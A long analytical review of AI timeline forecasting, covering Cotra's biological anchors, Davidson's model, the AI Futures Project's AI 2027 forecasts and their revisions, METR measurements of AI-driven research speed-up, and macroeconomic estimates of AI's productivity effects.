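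For the lifetime anchor, Cotra estimated how much a brain computes between birth and age 32. At roughly 10^15 operations a second for about a billion seconds, the total is 10^24 operations. She thought this was much too low, partly because machines are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts, and settled on 10^28. For the evolution anchor, she estimated the computation done by every nervous system since the first neurons. She assumed that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time, each computing about as much as a nematode worm, and got 10^41 operations.

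Three more anchors start from an artificial neural network with roughly the brain's processing power. The training compute is then

operations per second of experience × seconds of experience per lesson × number of lessons.

Cotra estimated the number of lessons from how much data existing networks needed for their size. The middle term, the feedback time, is how long the system must act before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. Cotra made separate anchors for feedback times of seconds to minutes, hours to days, and months to years. For the last of the six anchors, the genome anchor, she assumed a long feedback time and a network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes.

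She gave the six anchors a combined 90 percent of the probability and reserved the other 10 percent for the possibility that all of them were far too low.

### From operations to a date

Cotra expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years, so a dollar would buy about 1.3 times as much computation each year as the year before. She expected spending on the largest training run to double every two years, or grow about 1.4-fold a year. She also assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three and a half years, which is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much computation each year. Together, these trends would multiply effective compute by about 2.4 each year (1.4 × 1.3 × 1.3).

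GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 operations to train. A requirement of 10^35 is twelve orders of magnitude higher, an order of magnitude being a factor of ten. If effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year, the wait in years is

12 / log₁₀ *g*.

With *g* = 2.4 this is about 32 years, which gives 2052. The table repeats the sum for each anchor.

| Anchor | Median requirement (operations) | Weight | Date at 2.4 times a year |
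|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 2033 |
| Neural network, short feedback | 10^32 | 15% or 20% | 2044 |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% | 2046 |
| Neural network, medium feedback | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 2050 |
| Neural network, long feedback | 10^37 | 20% or 15% | 2057 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 2067 |

Two of the weights are uncertain because the sources disagree. Epoch AI gives 15 percent for short feedback and 20 percent for long, while Marius Hobbhahn's *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022) gives 20 percent for short and 15 percent for long.

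Cotra's actual model is more careful than this sum. Each anchor is a range of possible requirements, and together they span more than 20 orders of magnitude, so the model gives a probability for each year. The projection starts in 2025, by which time she expected a rapid increase to have brought the largest training run to $1 billion and about 4 × 10^26 operations. Spending stops doubling in the early 2040s, when it reaches 1 percent of the largest economy, and the price of computation eventually stops falling. The model gave transformative AI a probability of about 8 percent before 2030, 47 percent before 2050 and 78 percent before 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050.

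### Letting AI help

Cotra's model leaves out the effect of AI on the speed of its own development. Her colleague Tom Davidson added this effect in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy. He kept her range of compute requirements and, like her, calculated effective compute as software quality times computation per dollar times dollars spent. But in his model, AI systems gradually take over research on chips and algorithms. They also make the economy grow, which pays for larger training runs.

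If AI can do a share *x* of research tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, and research output rises to at least 1/(1 − *x*) times its old level. AI systems can also do far more of the automated tasks than people did, but the gain from this depends on how much the remaining human tasks limit research output. Davidson guesses that output rises to at most 1/(1 − *x*)³ times its old level. Automating half the tasks would therefore multiply output by between 2 and 8, and automating three quarters by between 4 and 64.

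With his preferred settings, AI that can do 20 percent of all cognitive tasks needs 10^32 operations, and AI that can do all of them needs 10^36. Going from the first to the second takes about twelve years without help from AI and about five with it. He then ran the model many times with randomly chosen settings, and the median time was three years.

Davidson's median date for AI that can do all cognitive tasks was 2043, compared with 2053 from Cotra's model. He attributed about six years of the difference to AI's help and about two to faster growth in spending. For algorithmic progress, he chose a cautious assumption like Cotra's, a doubling every 2.5 years, though most measurements in particular fields showed one every one to two years. He thought a faster rate would bring the date forward by only two to five years.

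### What the growth rates turned out to be

Nobody can check these dates yet. By December 2026 AI had not made the economy grow ten times as fast, but most forecasters expected this to happen well before 2050, and in 2022 Cotra had moved her median to 2040. The yearly growth rates are easier to check. John Crox compared Davidson's rates with Epoch AI's data in 2025, and Alexander (2026) used the comparison to judge Cotra's rates in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*.

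| Yearly growth factor | Cotra's assumption | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | 1.4 | about 2.5 |
| Computation per dollar | 1.3 | 1.35 to 1.6 |
| Training compute | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute | 2.4 | 10.7 |

Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson expected AI to get 3.6 times better each year. This is probably a slip, because he gives the same figure for the measured growth of training compute alone. Cotra's assumptions multiply to about 2.4, and Crox gives about 2.5 for Davidson's original model. At 3.6 times a year, the twelve orders of magnitude would take 22 years instead of the 32 they take at 2.4.

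At the measured rate of 10.7 times a year, they take about 12 years, which gives 2032. That rate also narrows the range of dates across the six anchors, from 2033–2067 at Cotra's rate to 2025–2037.

Alexander considers Cotra's forecasts of spending and price close to the truth. Measured spending has grown faster than the factor of 1.4 a year she forecast, but that figure applied only from 2025. Before then she expected training compute to grow four- or fivefold a year, and the largest runs of 2025 used between 10^26 and 10^27 operations, about what she had predicted. Her spending forecast will prove wrong only if spending keeps growing as fast after 2025.

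This attributes most of the error to algorithmic progress. Her own rates give a date of about 2045 if we use the medium-feedback anchor, start from her figure of 4 × 10^26 operations in 2025, count the improvement in algorithms since 2020 and apply her limit on spending. Changing only algorithmic progress to 3.0 moves the date to about 2032, and also changing the growth of training compute to 3.6 moves it to about 2030.

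### How the rate of algorithmic progress went wrong

Cotra wrote that algorithmic progress was the variable she had spent the least time on. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They retrained six image-recognition systems dating from 2012 to 2019 and found that the best of the later ones needed 44 times less computation to match the 2012 system. The computation needed therefore halved every 16 months, or fell by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

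She then lowered the rate to about 1.3, reasoning that researchers had been competing directly on that image test but couldn't work directly on a transformative system that didn't exist. Such a system might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement.

These reasons were sensible, but they pushed the estimate the wrong way. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between tasks, because easy tasks leave little room to improve. Recognising the images in the 2012 test had become easy, while the leading language models were working on hard problems. Without Cotra's adjustment to her source's figure, the simple sum would still have given a date of about 2044, so roughly half of the error came from her judgement and the rest from data on the wrong kind of task.

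### Crox's other correction

Crox made two changes to Davidson's model. Using Epoch AI's growth rates moved the date for automating the whole economy from about 2040 to late 2034. Crox then lowered the requirement from 10^36 operations to 2 × 10^32. Alexander reports that Crox got 2030 but mentions only the first change.

Crox based this lower figure on what AI could already do. He guessed that the best models of late 2024 could automate 2.5 percent of AI research tasks, and that they had been trained with about 10^27 operations of effective compute. In Davidson's model, going from 1 percent of tasks to all of them takes six orders of magnitude more effective compute, so Crox could work out how much more was needed. With both changes, the model gave late 2028 for his central case, and he put the average over his scenarios at about 2030.

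Starting from existing AI is better than starting from worms and brains, but the 2.5 percent was still a guess, and Crox thought anything from 1 to 10 percent was reasonable. In his most aggressive scenario, AI would be able to do every task by the end of 2026, which has not happened.

### A route nobody knows

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the whole method in 2021. His argument resembles Popper's. He expected developers to reach human-level AI by a route nobody yet knew, which could use computation so differently that figures about brains or current networks would be irrelevant. He compared Cotra to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 had estimated the brain's computing power and forecast human-level machines for 2010 to 2020. Yudkowsky also pointed out that Cotra's date was thirty years away, and that AI forecasts tend to give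 a date about that far ahead whenever they are made.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, answered that the anchors are useful for setting a limit. He made this case in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* and *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. If developers can afford a brute-force method by 2050, any cheaper method they discover can only bring the date forward. He also thought Moravec had done rather well. Karnofsky expected transformative AI around 2060, and even if Moravec's 1988 forecast missed by forty or fifty years, it would still have been better than assuming, as most people did, that such AI was nowhere near.

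Cotra's report contains the same argument about methods that need less computing power. But she also listed reasons for delay, such as missing data and regulation, and concluded that her result was best read as "a rough central estimate". So Karnofsky was defending a weaker claim than most readers took from the report. The year 2050 still looks reasonable as a soft upper limit, but it now looks about twenty years too late as a central estimate.

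Yudkowsky replied to the argument about limits that the brute-force method might never work. He suspected that GPT-3's exact design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving at about the level expected of GPT-4. Language models have gone far beyond that level, but developers also changed how they train them, so nobody has tested his exact claim. Alexander thinks that no new approach of the kind Yudkowsky expected had appeared by early 2026, and that progress had mostly followed measurable trends in computation.

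Yudkowsky did better on the date. He had reasoned that either existing methods would soon succeed or the many people looking for better ones would find some, and that both outcomes suggested a date before 2050. He did not need to name the better method. Similarly, in the earlier calculation about substitutes for coal, having ten uncertain candidates made it likely that at least one would succeed.

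### A sound method or a lucky average?

A critic who answered Alexander in 2026 thought he had been too kind to Cotra. If someone multiplies five guesses, each typically too high or too low by a factor of two, the errors partly cancel and the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 4.7. But if one of the guesses has nothing to do with the question, the product is worthless however good the other four are. The critic thought the evolution anchor was such a guess, because the nervous systems of worms are no guide to how much computation an engineer needs, and that someone who keeps such a figure in the average has probably made other mistakes too.

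Alexander had already pointed out that the extreme anchors cancel out, and the table of anchors confirms that using only the human brain with a feedback time of hours to days gives nearly the same result. This doesn't show that the human-brain anchor is right, and Alexander accepts that its plausible result may have been luck.

There is a little evidence about the anchors themselves. At the measured growth rate, effective compute passed the lifetime anchor's 10^28 operations in about 2025, and AI did not transform the economy. At the same rate, it will reach the short-feedback anchor in about 2029. If transformative AI has not arrived by then, the higher anchors will become more likely. If it arrives much earlier, all the anchors except the lowest will have been too high.

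Alexander also tried to test the anchors with data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of task AI models can complete. In February 2026 he wrote that models were about to reach tasks that take a person a day, and concluded that feedback within seconds was not enough for human-level AI. Models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. But Cotra's variable is how long a model must act in training before it gets useful feedback, which is different from the length of task it can complete. A model trained on short exercises might still manage long tasks, so METR's results cannot rule out the anchor that assumes feedback within seconds.

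### Which numbers matter most

The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's report rested on the assumption that Moore's law would continue. If chips keep getting cheaper, developers can eventually afford any amount of computing power, even the amount required by the evolution anchor. Nostalgebraist added in passing that the forecast of algorithmic progress came from a single paper about image recognition. Alexander thinks the main complaint was wrong, because chips have kept improving, but that Nostalgebraist was right to suspect that one or two poorly researched numbers could decide the result.

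In the formula for the wait, with growth of 2.4 times a year, a tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by 1 / log₁₀ 2.4, or 2.6 years, however far off the date is. An error in the growth rate changes the whole wait in proportion. Raising algorithmic progress from 1.3 to 3.0 times a year cuts the wait in the simple calculation from 32 years to 16, as much as lowering the requirement about a millionfold. Critics argued mostly about the requirement, partly because the anchors were strange and the growth rates looked ordinary.

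Daniel Kokotajlo recalls replacing the inputs in Cotra's spreadsheet with his own at the time and getting a median of about 2030. People can also accept the inputs but reject the result. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that superforecasters' estimates of prices and spending from the 2022 tournament, when put into Cotra's model, gave a probability of about 35 percent for transformative AI by 2070. When the organisers asked the superforecasters directly, their median answer was 3.75 percent.

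Hobbhahn, who later founded the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, made the most accurate criticism of the numbers. He thought algorithmic progress was faster than Cotra assumed, doubling every 1.3 to 1.6 years, and his version of the model gave a median of 2036. He also objected that using single values for algorithmic progress and the price of computation made her model too confident. If she had treated 1.3, 2 and 3 as equally likely values for algorithmic progress, the simple sum would have given 2052, 2041 and 2036.

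Even Hobbhahn's best guess for algorithmic progress was only 1.5 to 1.7 times a year, about half the measured rate, which is a doubling every seven or eight months. The one thing he had expected to slow AI down was weaker progress in chips, and he later withdrew that too. Davidson had already estimated the effect of faster algorithmic progress, but all the rates he compared were slower than the measured one, and such a comparison is only useful if it includes values close to the true rate.

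*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* (2022) argued that the report should not make anyone much more certain about the date than they already were, because its estimate of the computing power required is spread over more than 20 orders of magnitude. Growth rates measured since then have weakened this objection, since each order of magnitude takes fewer years when effective compute grows faster.

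### Wrong value or missing variable?

Most of the error up to 2025 came from a wrong value for a variable that Cotra's model included, the rate of algorithmic progress. Correcting that rate removes most of the gap between her date and current forecasts. If Crox's guess about what AI could already do was right, Cotra's requirement was also too high.

Cotra's spending variable already covered longer training runs, though Alexander lists their length as something she left out. The variable was the cost of the largest run, and running the same chips for twice as long costs about twice as much.

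Reasoning at answer time is a better candidate for a missing variable. Since late 2024, developers have trained AI models to work through a problem at length before answering, so a model can do better by using more computation on each question. Cotra's forecasting model includes only the computation used in training. Davidson's also includes the computation available for running AI systems, but mainly as a limit on how many copies can work at once.

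The 2026 critic saw these reasoning models as the kind of surprise Yudkowsky had predicted. AI kept improving quickly even though GPT-5 probably used less than ten times the training compute of GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Others replied that longer thinking soon costs more than hiring a person, so it can't replace larger training runs for long. Alexander accepts that the change shows up in METR's measurements but thinks it too small to matter over twelve orders of magnitude.

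Reasoning at answer time counts as a missing variable only if it determined the outcome. It did not cause most of the error in Cotra's growth rate. Crox was already using the threefold figure for algorithmic progress in February 2025, when reasoning models were only a few months old, so that figure mostly reflects earlier improvements in training. Reasoning at answer time may still help determine when transformative AI arrives.

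Effective compute itself blurs the distinction. Algorithmic progress includes anything that gets more out of the same computation, so almost any improvement can count, even a new way of reasoning, and it is hard for a new invention to fall outside the model. Forecasters are then extending the combined effect of inventions they cannot name, as with the price of solar panels. The measure also assumes that a better algorithm multiplies effective compute by the same factor on every task and at every scale. If that stops being true, the forecast will fail because the relation between its variables has changed.

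Cotra left out AI's help with its own development, which Davidson included. That omission could still matter. Alexander wrote in February 2026 that this help had barely begun to have effects, so it explains little of Cotra's error up to then. In Davidson's formulas, research output doubles once AI does between a fifth and a half of the tasks.

If AI reaches that share, a forecast that extends the 10.7 could use too slow a rate, as Cotra's did, because the figure comes from years when people did nearly all the research. AI Futures, the group behind AI 2027, still uses effective compute in its 2026 model, but estimates how much is needed from METR's measurements of what AI can do instead of from the brain.

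## Do newer AI forecasts, with more variables and frequent updates, do better?

Critics argued over Cotra's 2050 estimate for years. The AI Futures Project publishes new dates every few months, so its mistakes show up sooner. Its best-known work, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a month-by-month story of how a leading company might automate programming early in 2027 and, within about a year, build superintelligence (AI much better than the best people at every mental task).

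Kokotajlo thought 2027 was the most likely single year, but by publication his median, the date he thought equally likely to be too early or too late, was 2028. Many readers took 2027 for the group's prediction. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested reading the story as an unusually fast case. Eli Lifland, another of the writers, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that the timelines model published with the story mostly explained their reasoning. Moving the plot to another year would have taken too much work.

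### From fifteen minutes to ten years

The timelines model starts from METR's time horizons. METR gives AI models software tasks and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. A model with an 80 percent time horizon of one hour completes about four in five tasks that take a person an hour. In early 2025 the best models had an 80 percent time horizon of about 15 minutes. Time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every three and a half months since 2024.

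Lifland and his colleague Nikola Jurkovic forecast when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI researcher's coding work thirty times as fast and thirty times as cheaply. Jurkovic thought AI would need a time horizon of a month and a half, and Lifland thought it would need ten years. They extended the trend to those thresholds, added a few months for the AI to become cheap, and then shortened the wait because AI would speed up the research. A second method, which they preferred, estimated when AI would master a set of research tasks called RE-Bench and added time for each gap between those tasks and real work.

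For the trend itself, they gave about 40 percent probability to steady doubling every 4.5 months and about 40 percent to a faster curve, on which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If *H*₀ is the time horizon at the start, *T*₀ the length of the first doubling and *α* the reduction, the faster curve after time *t* is

*H* = *H*₀(1 − *αt*/*T*₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − *α*)).

The bracket reaches zero, and the time horizon becomes infinite, when *t* = *T*₀/*α*. With their figures, this happens at 45 months, or around the end of 2028. The table shows how long each curve takes to reach the thresholds, assuming 2,000 working hours a year and leaving out the other adjustments.

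| Start and threshold | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes to 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes to 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds to 1.5 months | 206 months | 45 months |

The last row comes from a test by a Reddit user, who ran the full model with a starting time horizon of 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, and the median was 2035.

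### What titotal found

titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, reported that test and worked out the formula, which the group had described only in words. titotal, a computational physicist, accepted that a curve can be useful for a few years even if it later becomes infinite. But a curve on which the starting point hardly matters needs good evidence, and *α*, which matters a great deal, had no uncertainty attached. Halving it to 5 percent moves the ten-year threshold from 37 months to 51.

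The group had offered three main reasons for the faster curve. The first was that companies had begun releasing models sooner after training them. titotal showed that this is evidence against the faster curve, because shorter delays make progress look faster than it is. The second was that going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks seems easier than going from one day to two. titotal doubted this, especially for AI, which learns from examples and has far fewer examples of long projects. The third was the recent speed-up in METR's data, which was based on a few models and could have been a single jump.

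titotal also thought the model fitted the past badly. METR's long-run trend gives about ten doublings in the six years before 2025. A doubling time of 4.5 months gives sixteen, so extending even the steady curve back to 2019 produces a time horizon about fifty times too short. There were differences between the text and the code as well. The text fitted an S-shaped curve to past RE-Bench scores, but the simulation used dates that the forecasters had chosen by judgement. A graph the group had shared online did not match a typical run of its own model.

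titotal then told six stories that could fit the same few points and lead to very different futures. The difficulty is easy to reproduce with the group's two curves. After one year, the faster curve is only about 20 percent above the steady one, well within METR's margin of error. After 29 months it is eleven times higher.

Lifland, answering for himself and Kokotajlo, paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, dropped the argument about release delays and promised to correct the graph and the text. An updated model, which he had already written, gave a median of 2029 or 2030 and a 25 to 40 percent chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. He kept the faster curve, arguing that nobody could yet test every part of such a model without leaving out factors that matter, and that theirs was still the "least bad" available. One reader replied that people who choose both the curve and its settings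 by intuition might as well draw the graph by hand.

That reply is too harsh, because titotal found the flaw by using a published formula, which a hand-drawn line would not have allowed. But it is right that most of the support for the date came not from the data but from the shape of the curve, which the forecasters had chosen.

### The Automated Coder

In December 2025 the group replaced this model with the AI Futures Model. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The model projects effective compute and originally used METR's time horizons to set how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. AI then takes over "research taste", the judgement about which experiments are worth running, and speeds up further research.

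The table shows the two main forecasters' medians. The milestones differ slightly, and the last one is harder to reach than an Automated Coder.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2030 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo), superhuman coder (Lifland) |
| December 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 | Automated Coder |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | Automated Coder |
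| August 2026 | slightly earlier | slightly earlier | Automated Coder |
| November 2026 | 2027 | 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher |

The December medians were three to five years later than the date in the story, and the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported the change as a delay from 2027 to the early 2030s. The forecasters had moved their own medians by only about two years, mainly because they assumed in the new model that AI would speed up research less before it fully automated coding.

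AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reversed most of this. New models had kept to the fast trend in METR's data, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a four-month doubling time, that change alone moves his forecast about six months earlier.

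In the December model, Lifland had required a time horizon of about 125 years. The two men were using the same graph, but nobody knows what point on it corresponds to automating a programmer's job. A commenter on the December model thought ten years was enough, since a person does about that much programming in a career. Kokotajlo thinks the time horizon must eventually become infinite if AI is to beat people at tasks of every length. Another commenter defended him by arguing that people can do things no field mouse could do in any amount of time, so by a mouse's standard our time horizon is infinite. The first commenter replied that chess programs have been far better than any human for years but still cannot solve infinitely long puzzles.

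### When the measure runs out

Time horizons were also becoming harder to measure. In January 2026 Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted that the best 50 percent time horizon would rise from about 5 hours to 24 by the end of the year. Only weeks later, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a range from 5.3 to 66. The model could do nearly all the tasks in the test, few of which were long. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that METR was still finding capabilities harder to measure.

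So Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways to date the Automated Coder. One extends the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which they prefer, extends "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. If uplift is *u* today, *u* − 1 doubles every *d* months and an Automated Coder means an uplift of *U*, the wait is

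*d* × log₂[(*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1)].

Kokotajlo used *u* = 2, *d* = 5 and *U* = 20, which gives 21 months from August 2026, or May 2028. But Anthropic's staff had reported an uplift of 4 in April, and the corrected survey data suggested a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Substituting those two values gives May 2027. METR had measured an uplift of as little as 1.04 in an experiment it considered biased downwards, and using that value with Kokotajlo's other figures gives spring 2030.

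All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found encouraging. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that its forecasters might have chosen their settings with the expected answer in mind, although they tried not to look at the results first. The methods also share the same projections of computing power and research progress, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent methods would be.

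### Scoring the story

The group has also checked the story against events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. They later raised this to 75 percent, and the August update gave a range of 70 to 90 percent. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the best model scored 74.5 percent in mid-2025, below the predicted 85 percent. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the story.

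Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the graph that titotal criticised. This is a good result for the model's first year, but it cannot show that the faster curve is right, since the two curves are much the same over that period.

The story did less well on politics. It had the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which had not happened. Similarly, *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) finds that most of the technical predictions in Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), held up, but most of the political and cultural ones did not. The technical predictions extended trends on graphs, and the political ones had no such trends to extend.

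Most other forecasters underestimated even technical progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters were further off than AI experts, as in the 2022 tournament. Only the heads of AI companies were too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd's own trend extrapolations were also too low, so a simpler forecast would not necessarily have done better.

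### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Between August and October 2026, METR's staff examined how fast Anthropic was improving its models and how much of the improvement was due to AI. They compared the rate at which the models gained points on an index of many benchmarks with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025. The index measures the results of research, on tasks with clear answers, rather than the time AI saves each programmer.

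METR's main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

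Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the redacted material included the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Forecasters need that analysis more than the headline figure, because it bears on whether the acceleration will continue. Mowshowitz also points out that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. Unreleased models make that explanation much less plausible, but few people can examine them.

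Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their dates again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They calculated that AI was now making progress 1.7 times as fast, about what four fifths of the extra speed would give, and five months earlier than in the story. In August, even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4 percent.

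An observation that had a 4 percent chance under a model should lower confidence in that model. Suppose someone was 90 percent sure that the August model was roughly right, and thought such a speed-up had a 40 percent chance if the model was wrong. Bayes' rule lowers the 90 percent to (0.9 × 0.04) / (0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.4), or 47 percent. Lifland and colleagues agreed that the model had been wrong and looked for the cause, but reached no firm conclusion.

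They nevertheless used it, keeping only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7 figure. In these futures, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than only the best human ones. The date was later when they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. All the forecasters settled on 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development, and gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all office work would arrive before 2028.

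The size of the surprise depends on which METR figure is used. METR's figure of 1.4 for all companies, with the same 80 percent credited to AI, gives a speed-up of about 1.3. Mowshowitz reports that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, so a speed-up of about 1.3 would have surprised people much less.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that people have revised their forecasts too quickly. He initially endorsed METR's findings, but now thinks that growth in the computing power used for experiments, as distinct from training, is a likely cause of the acceleration. He also objects that METR's evidence does not address the usual reason for expecting a long delay between automated AI research and AI that surpasses experts in every field, which is that AI will lack data from the other fields. This second objection does not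 weaken the forecast for AI research, but it considerably weakens the one for office work.

### Learning, or chasing the newest number?

Good forecasters should not be able to predict the direction of their own next revision. If Kokotajlo expected his median to be earlier next month, he would already have a reason to move it today. But a median can drift later without the forecaster having made a mistake. Someone who gives the event the same chance of happening every month has to move the median a month later each month it doesn't happen.

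By this standard, Kokotajlo's early record looks worse than his recent one. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives his median for human-level AI as about 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020, 2030 by the end of that year and 2027 by the end of 2022. All three revisions moved the date earlier, which suggests that he was slow to take in the evidence, though three large surprises could produce the same pattern. Since then he has moved his dates both earlier and later.

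Revisions can also be too large. When a forecaster starts with a probability *p* for a yes-or-no question, the squares of all later changes, including the final one to 0 or 1 when the answer is known, should add up to *p*(1 − *p*) on average. For a starting probability of 30 percent, that total is 0.21. A forecaster who goes from 30 to 60 percent and back twice has already reached a total of 0.36, and is probably reacting to noise. Nobody can apply this test properly to the group's published medians, because the milestone changed from the superhuman coder to the Automated Coder and then to the Superhuman AI Researcher. Since August the forecasts have also assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a government pause would not count against them.

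The April 2026 revision looks mostly like learning, since it followed new public measurements. The December and November revisions are harder to defend as a pair. In December the group lowered its estimate of how much AI speeds up research, and its dates moved years later. In November METR's report led the group to raise that estimate, and the dates moved earlier again. The model included this variable both times, so the error was in its value, which had enough influence to outweigh almost everything else. So far, the December model has done worse on this variable than the model it replaced.

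The extra variables did reveal the error quickly. A reader had asked whether anyone could test the December model before 2031. The updated model also predicted the research speed-up for each month, which allowed an earlier test. It failed that test within three months of the August update, long before any of its main predicted dates.

The November forecast can fail in the same way. If leading companies still need their human researchers at the end of 2027, the date it gave as likely will have been wrong. Before then, people could test its central assumption that AI's contribution to research keeps growing as the models improve. A speed-up still near 1.7 in the middle of 2027 would be strong evidence against that assumption. To check this, Anthropic would have to let METR repeat the measurement on the same index and publish the result.

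## Can AI's effect on the economy be derived from a few parameters?

Even if we knew when AI research would be automated, we wouldn't know how much richer AI will make the world. Economists have tried to calculate this from a few numbers. Their answers range from less than 1 percent more output over ten years to more than 30 percent more every year.

### Share times saving

Suppose people spend £4.60 of every £100 on tasks that AI makes 15.4 percent cheaper. They save 71p, so they can buy about 0.7 percent more than before. Acemoglu (2025) uses this reasoning in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* to estimate how much AI will add over ten years to total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital, the usual measure of technical progress). The reasoning rests on the economist Charles Hulten's 1978 result that, for small changes, the productivity gain equals the share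 of the economy's tasks affected times the average cost saving on them.

Acemoglu built both numbers from earlier studies. One estimated that language models could help with tasks worth 19.9 percent of the economy. Another, on computer vision, found that firms would profit from automating only 23 percent of the tasks it could do. Multiplying these figures gives 4.6 percent of the economy. Experiments suggested that AI would cut labour costs by 27 percent, and labour makes up 57 percent of the cost of these tasks, so their total cost would fall by 15.4 percent. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 15.4 percent gives a gain of 0.7 percent over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year.

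In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) put different values into the formula Acemoglu used and estimated almost as much productivity growth in one year as he had estimated for ten.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks exposed to AI | 19.9% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Saving in labour cost | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
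| Labour's share of the cost | 57% | 57% | 1.0 |
| Gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% | 9.7 |

The share of exposed tasks accounts for about half of the difference on a logarithmic scale. The 60 percent figure comes from a study of the abilities people use at work instead of their tasks. It also doesn't measure what share of national income those tasks represent, so Aghion and Bunel had to assume the two shares were similar.

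For the second input, Acemoglu used a figure based on current costs. Aghion and Bunel assumed that computing would get 22 percent cheaper every year, which would make half the tasks worth automating within ten years. If it got 50 percent cheaper every year, the share would be 80 percent. The lowest price of reaching a given AI test score has recently fallen by about 92 percent a year, so even 80 percent may be too low. But firms also have to pay to adapt AI to their own work, and that cost has probably fallen much more slowly.

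The two estimates of labour savings come from overlapping experiments. Acemoglu averaged a 40 percent gain for analysts and a 14 percent gain for customer-service staff in their first month with an AI assistant. Aghion and Bunel used a later figure of 25 percent for the customer-service staff, who had improved by then, and added a study in which programmers gained 56 percent. Acemoglu had left that study out because its task was too narrow. Using the lowest and highest values they found for every input, Aghion and Bunel got estimates from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year.

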